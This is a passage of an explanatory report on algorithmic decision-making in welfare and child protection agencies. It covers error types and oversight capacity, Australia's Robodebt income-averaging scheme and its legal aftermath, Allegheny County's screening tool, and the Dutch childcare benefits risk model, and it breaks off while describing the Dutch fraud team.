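# Lessons from Failed Algorithmic Systems in Welfare and Child Protection Agencies

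## What systems do these agencies use, and what is oversight capacity?

Welfare agencies pay benefits to people who are out of work, ill, old or raising children on little money. Child protection agencies take reports that somebody may be hurting or neglecting a child, and decide whether to step in. Both have more cases than their staff can study closely, and both use software for parts of the work. Automated decision-making is the use of software to make a decision about a person, or to carry out a step that largely determines that decision. Much of it is routine and works, but some has led agencies to bill people for debts they did not owe and accuse families of fraud they had not committed.

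The deploying agency is the public body that uses such a system in its own work. It is responsible for the results, whoever built the software. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about Australian federal agencies, says in *Automated Decision-making* (2025) that agencies hiring an outside supplier must still manage all the same risks, as well as the contract.

### Where software enters a benefit claim

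When someone loses a job and applies for a benefit, the agency first has to check what they earn and own and who else lives in their household to decide whether they are eligible. Staff used to work this out from documents. Agencies increasingly link their databases so that software can do it, according to *Leveraging technology and data advances to improve social programme coverage*, by the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. In some places, the software also adjusts the benefit later or enrols people automatically.

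In a published reply to an *Official Information Act request* (2025), New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development gave two examples of decisions it automates: granting a winter heating payment, and renewing some benefits at the 26-week reapplication when the system can confirm that the client has met every requirement. The ministry does not use automated decision-making to detect fraud, and a staff member must always handle sanctions. This division seems sensible, because a mistaken automatic sanction takes away a poor household's income, which is worse than the state losing some money on a mistaken grant.

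Other agencies go further and use software to select people for investigation. According to the barristers' magazine Counsel, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions has run new claims for advance payments through a model trained on past fraudulent claims since about 2022. The model gives each claimant a score, and staff review the claims above a threshold. The department also checks its data against other agencies' records for discrepancies. If an agency concludes that it has overpaid someone, it seeks to recover the debt, and software can calculate the sum and send the demand.

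Agencies also use software to help decide who gets attention or help sooner. After the pandemic, Canada had a backlog of benefit recalculations, and OECD (2025) describes a model that predicted the outcome of each one so that officers could sort the cases. In Los Angeles, researchers and the local government use a similar technique to find residents at high risk of becoming homeless for the first time, and then offer them help.

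### Where software enters a report of suspected child abuse

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used a tool to score reports of concern about children since August 2016, and has published an unusual amount about it. When someone calls, a screener checks the details with the caller and against official records, and adds anyone else in the household. The county must investigate every "child protective services" report, whatever its score. The county's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2024) explains that staff may decide not to investigate "general protective services" reports, which cover matters such as neglect, truancy and parents' drug use. These reports made up 79% of the total in 2017.

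For these reports, the screener runs the tool, which produces a score from 1 to 20. Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) describes rules that turn some scores into a default decision. The default is to investigate if the score is 18 to 20 and at least one child in the home is under 16, and not to investigate if the score is 1 to 12 and every child is aged seven or older. Supervisors can change either default. Investigators and later caseworkers do not see the score, so it can affect whether a family is investigated but not directly what the investigator concludes.

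In Allegheny, the software runs only after someone phones in a concern. The OECD describes a Dutch pilot in which the software generated the suspicion itself. Researchers combined children's height and weight with health workers' written comments to alert staff to possible abuse.

### Rules, scores and agents

Three types of system matter in this report. The first, rule-based systems, apply rules written by people and do not learn from data. In Catalonia, for example, when a household stops paying its energy bills, municipal staff enter the case into a shared platform. The platform retrieves the household's social and economic data, checks them against the legal criteria and fills in a report on whether the supplier must keep the power on. The OECD stresses in *Effective use of AI in Social Security* that the same inputs always give the same result. A person who disagrees with the result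 can therefore, in principle, trace the reason for it.

Readable rules can still be wrong or unfair. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rule that refuses a benefit to anyone with more than six months of continuous unemployment. The rule doesn't mention sex, but it may exclude women who took maternity leave.

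A risk score ranks people by the estimated chance of an outcome, such as fraud or harm to a child. Its weights are derived from past cases by a statistical method rather than set by hand. Allegheny's developers started with nearly 77,000 reports made between 2010 and 2014 and 800 recorded features of the people involved. Experts can inspect some of these models, including Allegheny's, according to Rystrøm and colleagues. Others are too complex for anyone to read, so an auditor can only test how they behave.

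An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out a series of actions, such as searching records, sending letters or changing a case file. Rystrøm and colleagues give Estonia's Bürokratt as an early public example. It began as a chatbot with hand-written rules, and the Estonian state is rebuilding it around a language model that can itself query government databases to deal with a citizen's question. The long-term plan is for it to coordinate the agents of different government bodies. An ordinary chatbot only gives answers, but those can do damage too. New York City's chatbot, for example, wrongly told employers that they could take a cut of their workers' tips.

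The label "AI" does little to distinguish these systems. The OECD counts the Catalan rules as AI under its own definition, but many researchers would not.

### The two kinds of error, and who bears them

A system that selects people can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a person the system wrongly flags, such as an honest claimant investigated for fraud or a safe child whose family gets a visit. A missed case is a person the system should have flagged but did not. Lowering the threshold for a flag catches more true cases but also produces more false positives, and no threshold eliminates both kinds of error.

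When the outcome is rare, false positives can easily outnumber correct flags. In a hypothetical example, 20 of 1,000 claims are fraudulent, and a score catches 16 of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the 980 honest claims, or 49. Investigators then have 65 flagged claims, about three in four of which are honest. As the OECD observes, whether that is tolerable depends on what a flag triggers. Wrongly stopping a payment is more serious than taking a second look at a file.

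Counting a system's errors requires knowing what really happened, and agencies often don't. They use a proxy, a recorded feature that stands in for something not measured. Allegheny County's website describes its *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* as estimating the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years, but the model predicts the likelihood that a judge will order the child's removal from home in that time. The two outcomes surely overlap, but removal also depends on who reports, who investigates and what the court does. An earlier version also predicted repeat reports, but the county dropped that outcome because a high score could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect.

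The choice of proxy can change the apparent error rate a great deal. The county cites a Californian study of a model much like its own. Of the children whom that model placed in its top 7%, 74.9% went into foster care, but only 33.0% had a substantiated allegation of abuse. Judged by foster care, a quarter of those children were false positives; judged by substantiated abuse, two thirds were. (Some of the gap may be neglect, which can also lead to foster care.)

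In benefit fraud, a missed case costs the government money, while a false positive harms the claimant. In child protection, both errors can harm the child. A missed case may leave a child with an abusive adult, and a false positive brings investigators into a home and may, at worst, end in an unnecessary separation. By its own account, Allegheny was making both errors before it had the tool. Staff investigated almost half of the lowest-risk cases and turned away one in four of the highest-risk ones. "Risk" here appears to be measured on the tool's own scale, which biases the figures somewhat in the tool's favor, but inconsistent human screening was a real problem.

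Errors may also affect some groups more than others. In February 2024, the British department's fairness analysis of its fraud detection system found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. A gap in referrals does not by itself prove that one group has more false positives, since actual fraud rates might also differ. The department saw no immediate concern about discrimination, partly because a human always makes the decision.

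Mistakes do more harm in these agencies than in most services. An overcharged shopper can go to another store, but a person living on a benefit has no other provider and often no savings to live on during a dispute. Appeals take time, documents and some confidence in dealing with officials. Evidence from Catalonia suggests that many people lack these. Before the region automated its energy reports, more than half of eligible households were missing out, by one estimate, because of the procedure and the paperwork. People who cannot get through an application will probably struggle with an appeal too. Automation can also spread an error far beyond one careless official's caseload. The Commonwealth Ombudsman warns that a single fault in an automated system can produce a very large number of invalid decisions.

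### Human review and oversight capacity

The usual safeguard is human review, in which an official examines a system's output before or after it takes effect. Review can change a decision only if the official has an override, the power to replace the system's result with a different one. Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) reports that staff followed 61% of the automatic "investigate" flags between December 2016 and November 2018 and overrode the other 39%.

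Elsewhere the reviewer may be there in name only, so a statement that a human always decides means little without knowing what that human is able to do. One risk is automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output without checking it enough. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, cites an experiment with 27 radiologists. Their accuracy in reading mammograms fell significantly when an AI system suggested the wrong answer, however experienced they were. Under European data protection guidelines, which Spain's regulator repeats in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, a decision still counts as solely automated if an official routinely applies what the system generates without any real influence on the result.

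Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories, each with a different level of support. Advisers had formal authority to override it, but excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override limited their capacity to do so. EDPS adds that some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides for fear of scrutiny from above.

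Those job centres lacked oversight capacity, which is the legal authority, skills, staff time and information an agency needs to find and correct a system's errors, and the power to stop the system. Legal authority comes first, because careful review cannot make an unlawful decision lawful. The Ombudsman tells agencies to identify the legal basis for the decision and, separately, for automating it. Where a statute leaves room for an official's judgement, agencies should not automate that judgement without independent legal advice.

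Oversight requires skills in law, data and the daily work of the service, because a programmer or lawyer working alone may miss an unlawful rule or a faulty data match. Staff time is easier to specify than skills. The EDPS *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) includes a maximum workload per shift and no other tasks during oversight work. Staff also need an audit trail for each decision and records of overrides and complaints, so that they can distinguish an unusual case from a fault affecting thousands of cases.

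Overriding a decision corrects one case but leaves the system running on all the others, so the power to stop the system is separate. The EDPS wants operators to be able to halt the whole system, without risk of reprisal, when they suspect a systemic fault. The Ombudsman wants agencies to plan for mass errors before launch, with options ranging from suspending decisions to waiving their effects for everyone.

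The oversight capacity described here is internal to the agency. Courts, tribunals, ombudsmen and parliaments oversee the agency from outside, usually after a complaint or scandal, and they depend on the records it has kept. A country can have strong courts even if an agency doesn't understand what its own software is doing. Oversight capacity also doesn't guarantee a good result. In the view of the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), a system that needs frequent human correction to avoid harm should not be used at all, and some of the best-known failures may have involved such systems.

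Australia's Robodebt was a rule-based system that compared welfare recipients' reported earnings with tax records and raised debts from the differences. It began as a pilot in 2015 and ran at full scale from 2016 to 2019. Between 2005 and 2019, Dutch authorities wrongly accused many families of childcare benefit fraud, using strict repayment rules and, in the later years, a risk score that picked out claims for checking. In Argentina, the province of Salta worked with Microsoft in 2017 and 2018 on a risk score meant to predict which girls would become pregnant as teenagers. Chile's Childhood Alert System, in pilot from 2019, used a risk score to rank children by the estimated chance that someone would violate their rights.

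The Australian and Dutch systems took money from large numbers of people. Salta's and Chile's were prediction projects, and there is much less evidence about whom they harmed, if anyone. This is partly because a family may never learn that its score was wrong, whereas people wrongly charged with a debt get a letter about it.

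## Why did Robodebt run for four years?

Two Australian departments shared responsibility for Robodebt. The Department of Human Services ran Centrelink, the service through which people claim benefits, and it designed the scheme and sent the letters. The Department of Social Services was in charge of policy and of the Social Security Act 1991, which sets how much each claimant is due. In 2014, before the first letter went out, Social Services advised that the method would need new legislation. Parliament never passed any, but Human Services kept using the method to raise debts until November 2019.

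### How averaging produced a debt

An Australian on an unemployment benefit reports earnings to Centrelink every fortnight, and the payment for that fortnight depends on them. The tax office holds a coarser record, the total each employer paid the person over the financial year. Robodebt's software divided this total into equal fortnightly amounts, a step called income averaging, and compared them with the earnings the person had reported at the time.

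When the averaged income was higher, the department wrote to ask the person to confirm or correct it, usually online. To correct it, people needed payslips or bank statements, which could date back to the 2010–11 financial year. If the person did not reply, or no longer had the records, the department treated the averages as fact, recalculated the benefit and billed the person for the difference.

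A simplified example shows how this can create a debt out of nothing. Someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses the job, and spends the other 13 on a benefit with no earnings. They correctly report zero to Centrelink for each of those fortnights. Their employer correctly reports A$26,000 for the year. Divided by 26, that makes A$1,000 a fortnight all year round. Suppose the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight. The averaged income then implies a benefit that is 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$450 lower in each fortnight, and the software calculates an overpayment of 13 × A$450 = A$5,850. The true overpayment is zero. (The real income test had more than one rate of reduction, which changes the sum but not the error.)

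Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. It can also understate what a claimant owes. Suppose a person receives the same benefit all year, earns A$400 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the rest, and reports none of these earnings. The real overpayment is 13 × A$150 = A$1,950. Averaging treats the person as earning A$200 every fortnight and produces a debt of 26 × A$50 = A$1,300. So the method was poor even at recovering money that people did owe, although the inflated debts caused the harm.

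Spotting these problems did not require expertise. When the Federal Court approved the first class action settlement in 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy said it should have been obvious to the government that many welfare recipients have no steady income, as The New Daily reported in *‘Shameful chapter’: Court approves $1.2b Robodebt settlement* (2021). Many people claim these benefits because their work is irregular or short-term.

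### What the department stopped doing

Before Robodebt, officers sometimes used averaging when they could find nothing better. Normally, an officer who saw a gap between tax and benefit records would look into it, and could ask the employer for fortnightly pay figures before calculating anything. Robodebt saved money by taking this work away from officers. In a case study, Clarke, Michael and Abbas (2023) describe the system's purpose as saving labour costs and recovering more overpayments, and note that it automated the inference, the decision and the action that followed.

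Somebody still had to find the old payslips, and the department passed that job to the person who got the letter. Shah's *Australia's Robodebt scheme* describes this as a reversal of the onus, in which recipients had to disprove an overpayment that the department had not proved and had less chance than before of reaching a case officer who could help. A casual worker who left a café job five years earlier often has neither the payslips nor a way to get them, whereas an employer has a payroll system and a legal duty to keep records.

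Volumes rose enormously. When officers did the checks by hand, the department completed around 20,000 a year. By the weeks before Christmas 2016 it was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to the Law Society Journal, LSJ. Government figures in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) count 220,439 reviews before 2017, 681,292 under a revised version that began early that year, and 247,459 under a third version from October 2018. That is about 1.15 million reviews, four fifths of them after the start of 2017. (A review did not always end in a debt, and one person could have several.)

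### The warnings, from 2014 to 2019

Social Services gave the first warning in late 2014, while Human Services was still developing the proposal. Social Services lawyers advised that a debt calculated by averaging income over a year might not be consistent with the Act, which bases each payment on income in that fortnight. The department's policy staff said the plan would need legislation. In February 2015 officials told Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services, that legislative change was needed. The proposal that went to Cabinet's budget committee a few weeks later stated that no legislative change was needed, though the plan still relied on averaging.

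An investigation by the National Anti-Corruption Commission partly explained this eleven years later. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, intentionally misled Social Services officers while they were preparing the Cabinet submission, according to the commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*. He knew of the 2014 advice at the time, Information Age reported in *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in robodebt rollout*. Catherine Holmes's public inquiry into the scheme found that Morrison had let Cabinet be misled by not asking why the need for legislation had vanished. Morrison rejects that finding. Cabinet could have stopped Robodebt before it harmed anyone, but most of the ministers had no reason to suspect a legal problem.

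The department began a pilot in April 2015 and expanded it in 2016. Its compliance officers soon saw files in which the averaged income bore no relation to what the person had earned. In early 2017 one of them, Colleen Taylor, wrote to the head of the department about the wrong debts the scheme was producing. Officers could fix a single file if the person rang and had the evidence, but only senior managers could change the program, and they kept it going.

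By then, newspapers were printing the stories of families who had received debt notices at Christmas. In December 2016 Alan Tudge, the Minister for Human Services, said on television, "We will find you, we will track you down", and added that people might end up in prison. Shah describes how, as criticism mounted, journalists received some recipients' personal information as part of a campaign to deter others from speaking out. Holmes thought the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality became apparent at the beginning of 2017, and found that the government chose to "double down" and insist that nothing about the system had really changed. The department rewrote its letters and changed the online process that year, but continued to average income.

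In January 2017, a lawyer in Social Services also wrote new advice that averaging could be acceptable as a last resort when no better information was available. Officials could cite this advice in support of the scheme, although it was hard to reconcile with the 2014 advice and hardly described a scheme that used averaging whenever a letter went unanswered.

On 8 March 2017 the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reheard disputed benefit decisions, set aside a debt based on averaging. Terry Carney, the law professor who decided the case, held that an average does not prove what a person earned in a particular fortnight, and that the department had to prove a debt. He decided several more cases the same way. The department neither appealed to a higher level of the tribunal, where decisions were published, nor accepted his reasoning and stopped averaging. The tribunal did not publish decisions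 at Carney's level, so later claimants and their lawyers usually did not know they existed.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman opened an investigation in January 2017. This was probably the best chance of ending the scheme early, since the office could ask both departments for their legal advice. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the office. The Ombudsman's report that April recommended clearer letters and more help for recipients. It left open whether averaging was lawful, and ministers cited it to defend the scheme. The deception doesn't fully explain this outcome. barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) points to "damning comments" by Holmes on the offices of both the Ombudsman and the federal information commissioner. The Ombudsman also had the power only to recommend that the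 scheme stop, not to order it.

Human Services also hired the consultancy PwC in 2017 to help with the scheme's operational problems. PwC drafted a report but never delivered a final one.

In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz gave Social Services draft advice that the Act did not allow debts to be based on averaging in this way. Social Services left the advice as a draft. The same year, the secretary of Human Services, Renée Leon, raised concerns about the scheme's lawfulness with that department's chief counsel. The third version of the scheme began in October and added another quarter of a million reviews.

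Two claimants finally took the question to the Federal Court in 2019, with help from Victoria Legal Aid. The department recalculated Madeleine Masterton's debt to zero after she sued, which left the court with little to decide. In September the Solicitor-General, the government's most senior legal adviser, advised the government that averaging alone could not support a debt. On 19 November the government announced that it would stop raising debts on that basis. On 27 November the Commonwealth agreed to court orders declaring the debt of the second claimant, Deanna Amato, invalid, without ever having defended averaging at a trial.

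Who deserves credit for ending Robodebt is disputed. Stuart Robert, the responsible minister in 2019, said he had acted promptly. Bill Shorten, a later minister and a political opponent, read out Holmes's findings page by page in *Transcript by The Hon Bill Shorten MP*. Holmes rejected Robert's claim to have acted promptly and named Leon as the first to take steps to end the scheme. Holmes also found that Robert had publicly cited figures on the accuracy of the debts that he knew could not be right.

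### Why nobody with the power to stop it did

A minister or the secretary of Human Services could have suspended Robodebt on any of these dates, but the people who understood the fault earliest could not. Lawyers could advise, officers could correct a file, and tribunal members could decide individual cases. Their warnings reached people who could act, but usually one at a time and in a form that was easy to treat as an isolated problem. The department could settle each dispute with a persistent claimant and keep billing everyone else.

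Why the people at the top did not act is harder to establish. Holmes's inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, had so little direct evidence that it had to reconstruct events from emails and briefs. Money seems the most likely motive. The first budget package that included the scheme was supposed to save A$1.5 billion over five years, according to Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*, and later budgets expanded the scheme. Once savings like these are in a budget, a minister who cancels the measure has to find the money elsewhere. Admitting that the method was unlawful would also have meant repaying everyone who had already paid.

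Human Services therefore understood its own software. Its oversight capacity included the information, people with the skills to interpret it, and managers with the authority to stop the scheme. Legal advice was also available from a neighbouring department. Robodebt could therefore be read as a failure of policy and not of technology. Murray, Cheong and Paterson (2023) lean partly towards that view in *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt*, arguing that the best protection against such systems is an ethical culture and accountability within institutions.

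But automation made the disaster much larger. At the old rate of 20,000 a year, staff would have needed 57 years to complete the 1.15 million reviews. Automation also removed a check on errors, because an officer who has to phone an employer will eventually notice that the averages are wrong, whereas software keeps applying the rule. In *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, iTnews quotes Holmes making a similar point about the system's rigidity, that once the rules were in the code, the system stayed as it was until a human changed them.

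### What the Royal Commission found

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023), which Holmes delivered on 7 July, describes Robodebt as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The department's income averaging gave inaccurate results and broke the Act's income rules, so a debt could be unlawful even when the person had been overpaid.

Justice Murphy's 2021 judgment gives the clearest count of the people affected by unlawful debts: about 433,000, against whom the Commonwealth had claimed at least A$1.76 billion. Shah puts the amount that it actually collected at A$746 million, from 381,000 people. The government refunded that money and cancelled the rest. (The A$1.76 billion includes the money collected, so the two sums should not be added together.)

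The scheme also made a net loss of about A$565 million before the latest compensation. It was meant to save A$4.7 billion but saved A$406 million and cost A$971 million, InQueensland reported in *Gross betrayal, dishonesty and collusion* (2023). The economic costs Holmes counted included running the scheme, hiring experts to repair it and holding inquiries into it.

The total human harm is impossible to calculate. Mothers of young men who had died by suicide after receiving debts told Holmes how their sons had struggled to clear their names, and Holmes was confident that there were other such deaths. Other recipients went hungry or lost access to credit. Many were already in difficulty, so nobody can say how many of these harms would have happened anyway. But that difficulty also made a demand for several thousand dollars so dangerous, and the department knew that many of its clients were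 in this position.

Two of the 56 recommendations deal directly with automation. Under Recommendation 17.1, the government would consider introducing a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. Where an agency automates decisions, people should have a clear path to review. The agency should explain on its website, in plain language, how the process works, and make its business rules and algorithms available for independent experts to examine. Under Recommendation 17.2, the government would consider creating a body, or expanding an existing one, with the power to monitor and audit automated decision-making for technical soundness, fairness and ease of use.

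Publishing the rule and creating an auditing body would both have helped, though perhaps less than one would hope. Had the department published its rule in 2015, a welfare lawyer could have worked out the A$5,850 example in an afternoon, and Carney's reasoning might have come two years sooner. But critics understood averaging well enough by January 2017, and most of the reviews came after that. Publishing a rule helps critics find its flaws sooner but doesn't make a government act on them. The auditing body in recommendation 17.2 is similarly limited, because it would have the power to monitor and audit systems but not to suspend them.

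Several less prominent recommendations fit the failures more closely. Budget proposals would have to state whether they need legislative change to be lawful, and include any legal advice on the question. Departments would have three months to finalise draft legal advice or record why they had not. The tribunal's successor would publish important first-level decisions on social security, and the law would require department heads to help the Ombudsman. Another recommendation would restore a six-year limit on recovering debts, which affects how long claimants must keep payslips.

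The government accepted all 56 of Holmes's recommendations, some only in principle, and committed to a legal framework for automated decisions. It refused her further request, made in a closing observation, to repeal the freedom of information exemption for Cabinet documents. Ministers have a reasonable case for arguing in private, but the misleading statement that launched Robodebt was in a Cabinet document, so journalists or claimants' lawyers who asked for it could expect a refusal. Holmes did not think recommendations were enough, and wrote that preventing a repeat would depend on the will of the government of the day.

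### Compensation and accountability

The department had twice pursued Katherine Prygodicz for a debt of more than A$14,000. She led the first class action, which the Commonwealth settled in November 2020. Most of the A$1.2 billion that newspapers reported as the settlement was refunds and cancelled debts. According to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*, the new money was A$112 million, which included legal costs and represented interest on what people had paid. Money magazine reports that 54% of recipients got less than A$300 and a quarter got less than A$50.

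When Justice Murphy approved that settlement in June 2021, he called the affair a "massive failure of public administration". But he was not convinced that the government had known from the start that the scheme was unlawful, and he preferred to assume a blunder rather than a conspiracy. That was a fair reading of the evidence before him. The Royal Commission later obtained over 958,000 documents from the Commonwealth, according to the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), and they made it much harder to believe that the government had been unaware of the problem.

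In September 2024, Gordon Legal, the firm behind the first case, used the new evidence to appeal against the 2021 settlement. The appeal, Knox v Commonwealth, ended in a second settlement, which the Federal Court approved on 23 June 2026. *New robodebt class action settlement*, by Services Australia (the successor to the Department of Human Services), divides the total of A$548.5 million into A$475 million in compensation, A$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A$60 million for administering the payments. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that about 125,000 people will share the compensation. The average payment is therefore A$3,800. SBS's *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* put the government's total bill at more than A$2.4 billion by the time of the approval.

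Claimants can choose a fixed payment or an individual assessment. Gordon Legal expects to make the fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027, and to begin paying individual assessments only in mid-2028. People had to register by May 2026, so anyone who failed to register because they missed or distrusted another official letter about Robodebt gets nothing from this settlement. Caulfield (2026) reported in *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* that the litigation funder took a separate dispute over its share to an appeals court in August 2026.

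Without a change in the law, the benefits system could have taken back some of the compensation, because it may count such payments as income. The parliamentary tracker OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026) records that Parliament passed the bill on 17 September 2026 and that it received royal assent the next day. The Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax* says the changes protect the payments from income tests and from rules that let the Commonwealth recover compensation. An exemption from income tax is to follow by mid-2027.

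Centrelink also used a related practice, income apportionment, which spread the earnings on a payslip across the benefit fortnights that the payslip overlapped. Australia's Parliament retrospectively validated that older practice in the *Social Security and Other Legislation Amendment (Technical Changes No. 2) Act 2025*, which also set up a scheme to resolve the resulting claims. The Act expressly did not validate Robodebt's averaging.

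Officials have faced milder consequences than one might expect from the findings. In 2024 the public service commissioner found that 12 current and former officials had broken the public service code of conduct a total of 97 times. Holmes had referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission in a sealed chapter, which became public in 2026. The commission first declined to investigate, but later reversed that decision and began investigating in April 2025. It heard from more than 40 witnesses and found that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and that the other four had not.

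The commission did not refer either of the two to prosecutors. Key admissions they made during the investigation are not admissible in criminal proceedings, and the commission judged the remaining evidence too weak to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. It made no recommendations of its own, reasoning that the government had already made the changes Holmes recommended to the budget process and to the way agencies answer the Ombudsman. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* reports that all the other investigations Holmes recommended in the sealed chapter are also complete.

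## What went wrong in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal?

A single faulty calculation produced the Robodebt debts. The Dutch scandal had four parts, and accounts of it often run them together. A strict repayment rule made families return a whole year's benefit over a small mistake. A risk score, called the risk classification model, picked applications for officials to check. A fraud team investigated childcare agencies, along with the parents who used them. The tax authority also kept a blacklist, a database of fraud signals about individuals. Of the four, only the risk score learned from data. (SyRI, a Dutch system for linking welfare data that a court stopped in 2020, was a separate project.)

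Toeslagen, the tax authority's benefits office, deployed the system and paid childcare benefit to about 583,000 households. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the benefit refunds up to 96% of childcare costs for a low-income family and a third for a high-income one. The office pays in advance and works out the correct amount afterwards, so there are always some families who have to pay something back.

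*De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), explains that the benefit's design relied on trust, because money was paid within eight weeks, before any check. One criminal group brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses, claimed benefits in their names and sent them home with a little cash. The benefits office had focused more on fraud since 2011, and this case strengthened that focus. Both the risk model and the fraud team date from 2013.

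### How a small error could cost a family everything

According to Amnesty International, a missing signature on the childcare contract, or a late or incomplete payment of the parents' share of the costs, was enough for the office to reclaim all the benefit already paid and stop future payments.

Suppose a family's childcare cost €11,000 in a year. The state paid €10,000 and the parents owed the other €1,000, but they could document paying only €800. A proportionate correction would have reduced the benefit to €9,818, the same share of €10,800 in costs, and the family would have returned €182. Under the all-or-nothing rule, it had to return the full €10,000, 55 times as much.

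If the office had labelled a parent a fraudster and the debt was above €3,000, it also added the label "intent or gross negligence" by default, without checking for either. Parents with this label could not repay in instalments, so the family in the example would have to repay the full €10,000 at once because of €200 it could not document. Officials used the threshold to get through thousands of requests for payment plans more quickly.

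The rule hit poor families hardest because they had received larger benefits and had less money to repay them. For the same childcare bill, a family reimbursed for 96% of the cost had to repay nearly three times as much as one reimbursed for a third.

It is less clear how far the statute itself required this. In December 2021 the government said that, in hindsight, the office had applied the law too strictly, which suggests that officials had some room to be lenient. But *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law"), the House of Representatives' 2024 parliamentary inquiry report, also blames the legislation, which erased the difference between fraud and mistakes. It concludes that the administrative courts knew how devastating the results were and failed to protect people.

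### How the model chose applications

From April 2013 to November 2019, the office ran the model every month before paying childcare and rent benefits, to score new applications and changes to existing ones. Staff trained the model on past applications that they had classed as correct or incorrect. The resulting scorecard gave points for several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the childcare. The points added up to a risk score between 0 and 1, and applications that more closely resembled earlier incorrect ones scored higher.

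One indicator was whether a person was a Dutch citizen. The model treated a Dutch citizen with a second nationality as Dutch and did not distinguish between other nationalities. The May 2018 scorecard gave 8 points for one value of this indicator and minus 1 for the other, without labelling them. The 8 points presumably went to non-citizens, since the office's director told investigators that not being Dutch raised the risk. The director added that citizenship alone could not produce a high score.

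The government told Amnesty that considering whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen did not mean using nationality as a risk factor. This defence is weak, because whether someone is Dutch is a question about nationality. The office had a legitimate reason to know applicants' nationality, since foreigners must be living in the country lawfully to get the benefit. But the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that the model had no indicator for lawful residence. The model instead used non-citizenship as a general warning sign.

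Dropping that indicator alone would not have made the model neutral. An analysis in April 2022 found that another indicator, "age-BSN" (the BSN is the Dutch citizen service number), also had a discriminatory effect. The people selected for checks were often single, on low incomes and without Dutch nationality.

An official then checked each selected application by hand. One employee said the 100 highest-scoring applications went to staff each month, while the office said it used a cut-off of 0.8 and then added the applications with the next highest scores. A later count found about 26,000 selected childcare applications over the 80 months, or roughly 325 a month, so the limit of 100 cannot have applied throughout.

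The official could not see which indicators had produced the score. If the official had known that a high score reflected an unusually distant nursery, they could have checked the address and moved on. Knowing only that the score was high, they had to look for anything wrong, and under the repayment rule a trivial fault could be enough to require repayment.

Accounts differ on whether families kept receiving payments during the check. Amnesty says that the benefits office suspended payments immediately. The office's own study, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), which went to the Dutch Senate (the Eerste Kamer), says that the office delayed payment only on new applications and that families who had reported a change kept receiving the old amount until the check was over.

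The model's stated purpose was to catch mistakes early and spare parents large repayments, but the 2024 inquiry found that the office confused the risk of a mistake with the risk of fraud.

### How selection feeds back into the training data

The office kept adding new examples of correct and incorrect applications to the training data. This can turn a small initial bias into a lasting one. Suppose 10,000 Dutch citizens and 1,000 non-citizens apply, and one in ten applications from each group contains a mistake. The office checks 5% of the citizens and finds 50 mistakes. It checks 20% of the non-citizens and finds 20. If it counts every unchecked application as correct, the recorded error rate is 0.5% for citizens and 2% for non-citizens. A model trained on these records will rate non-citizens as four times as risky, although the real error rates are identical. It will send more of them for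 checks, and the next set of records will seem to confirm that they are riskier.

The effect depends on how the office chose its training examples. If it used only checked applications, the recorded rate in this example would be 10% for both groups, and there would be no false pattern as long as officials judged both groups alike. The surviving records do not show whether it did so. The office did not document any training before March 2016 and says it cannot reconstruct the selections.

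There is also some evidence against a strong feedback effect, which would have kept the citizenship indicator in the model. The office removed the indicator in October 2018 because retraining had shown that it no longer helped to predict errors. The tax authority says the indicator stopped helping because better public information and a better application form had reduced mistakes.

A less obvious problem is that if an official cut a benefit because a parent had not answered a letter, the application could be recorded as "incorrect". The model would then partly learn to recognise people who struggle with paperwork, which is a poor proxy for not being entitled to the money.

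### The fraud team and the blacklist

The fraud team, the Combiteam Aanpak Facilitators (CAF), brought together several branches of the tax authority to find "facilitators", people who organised benefit fraud for others. It mostly investigated childcare agencies. Staff ran database queries, put the results in spreadsheets and looked for groups of people who seemed alike, for instance because they were related or shared a nationality.

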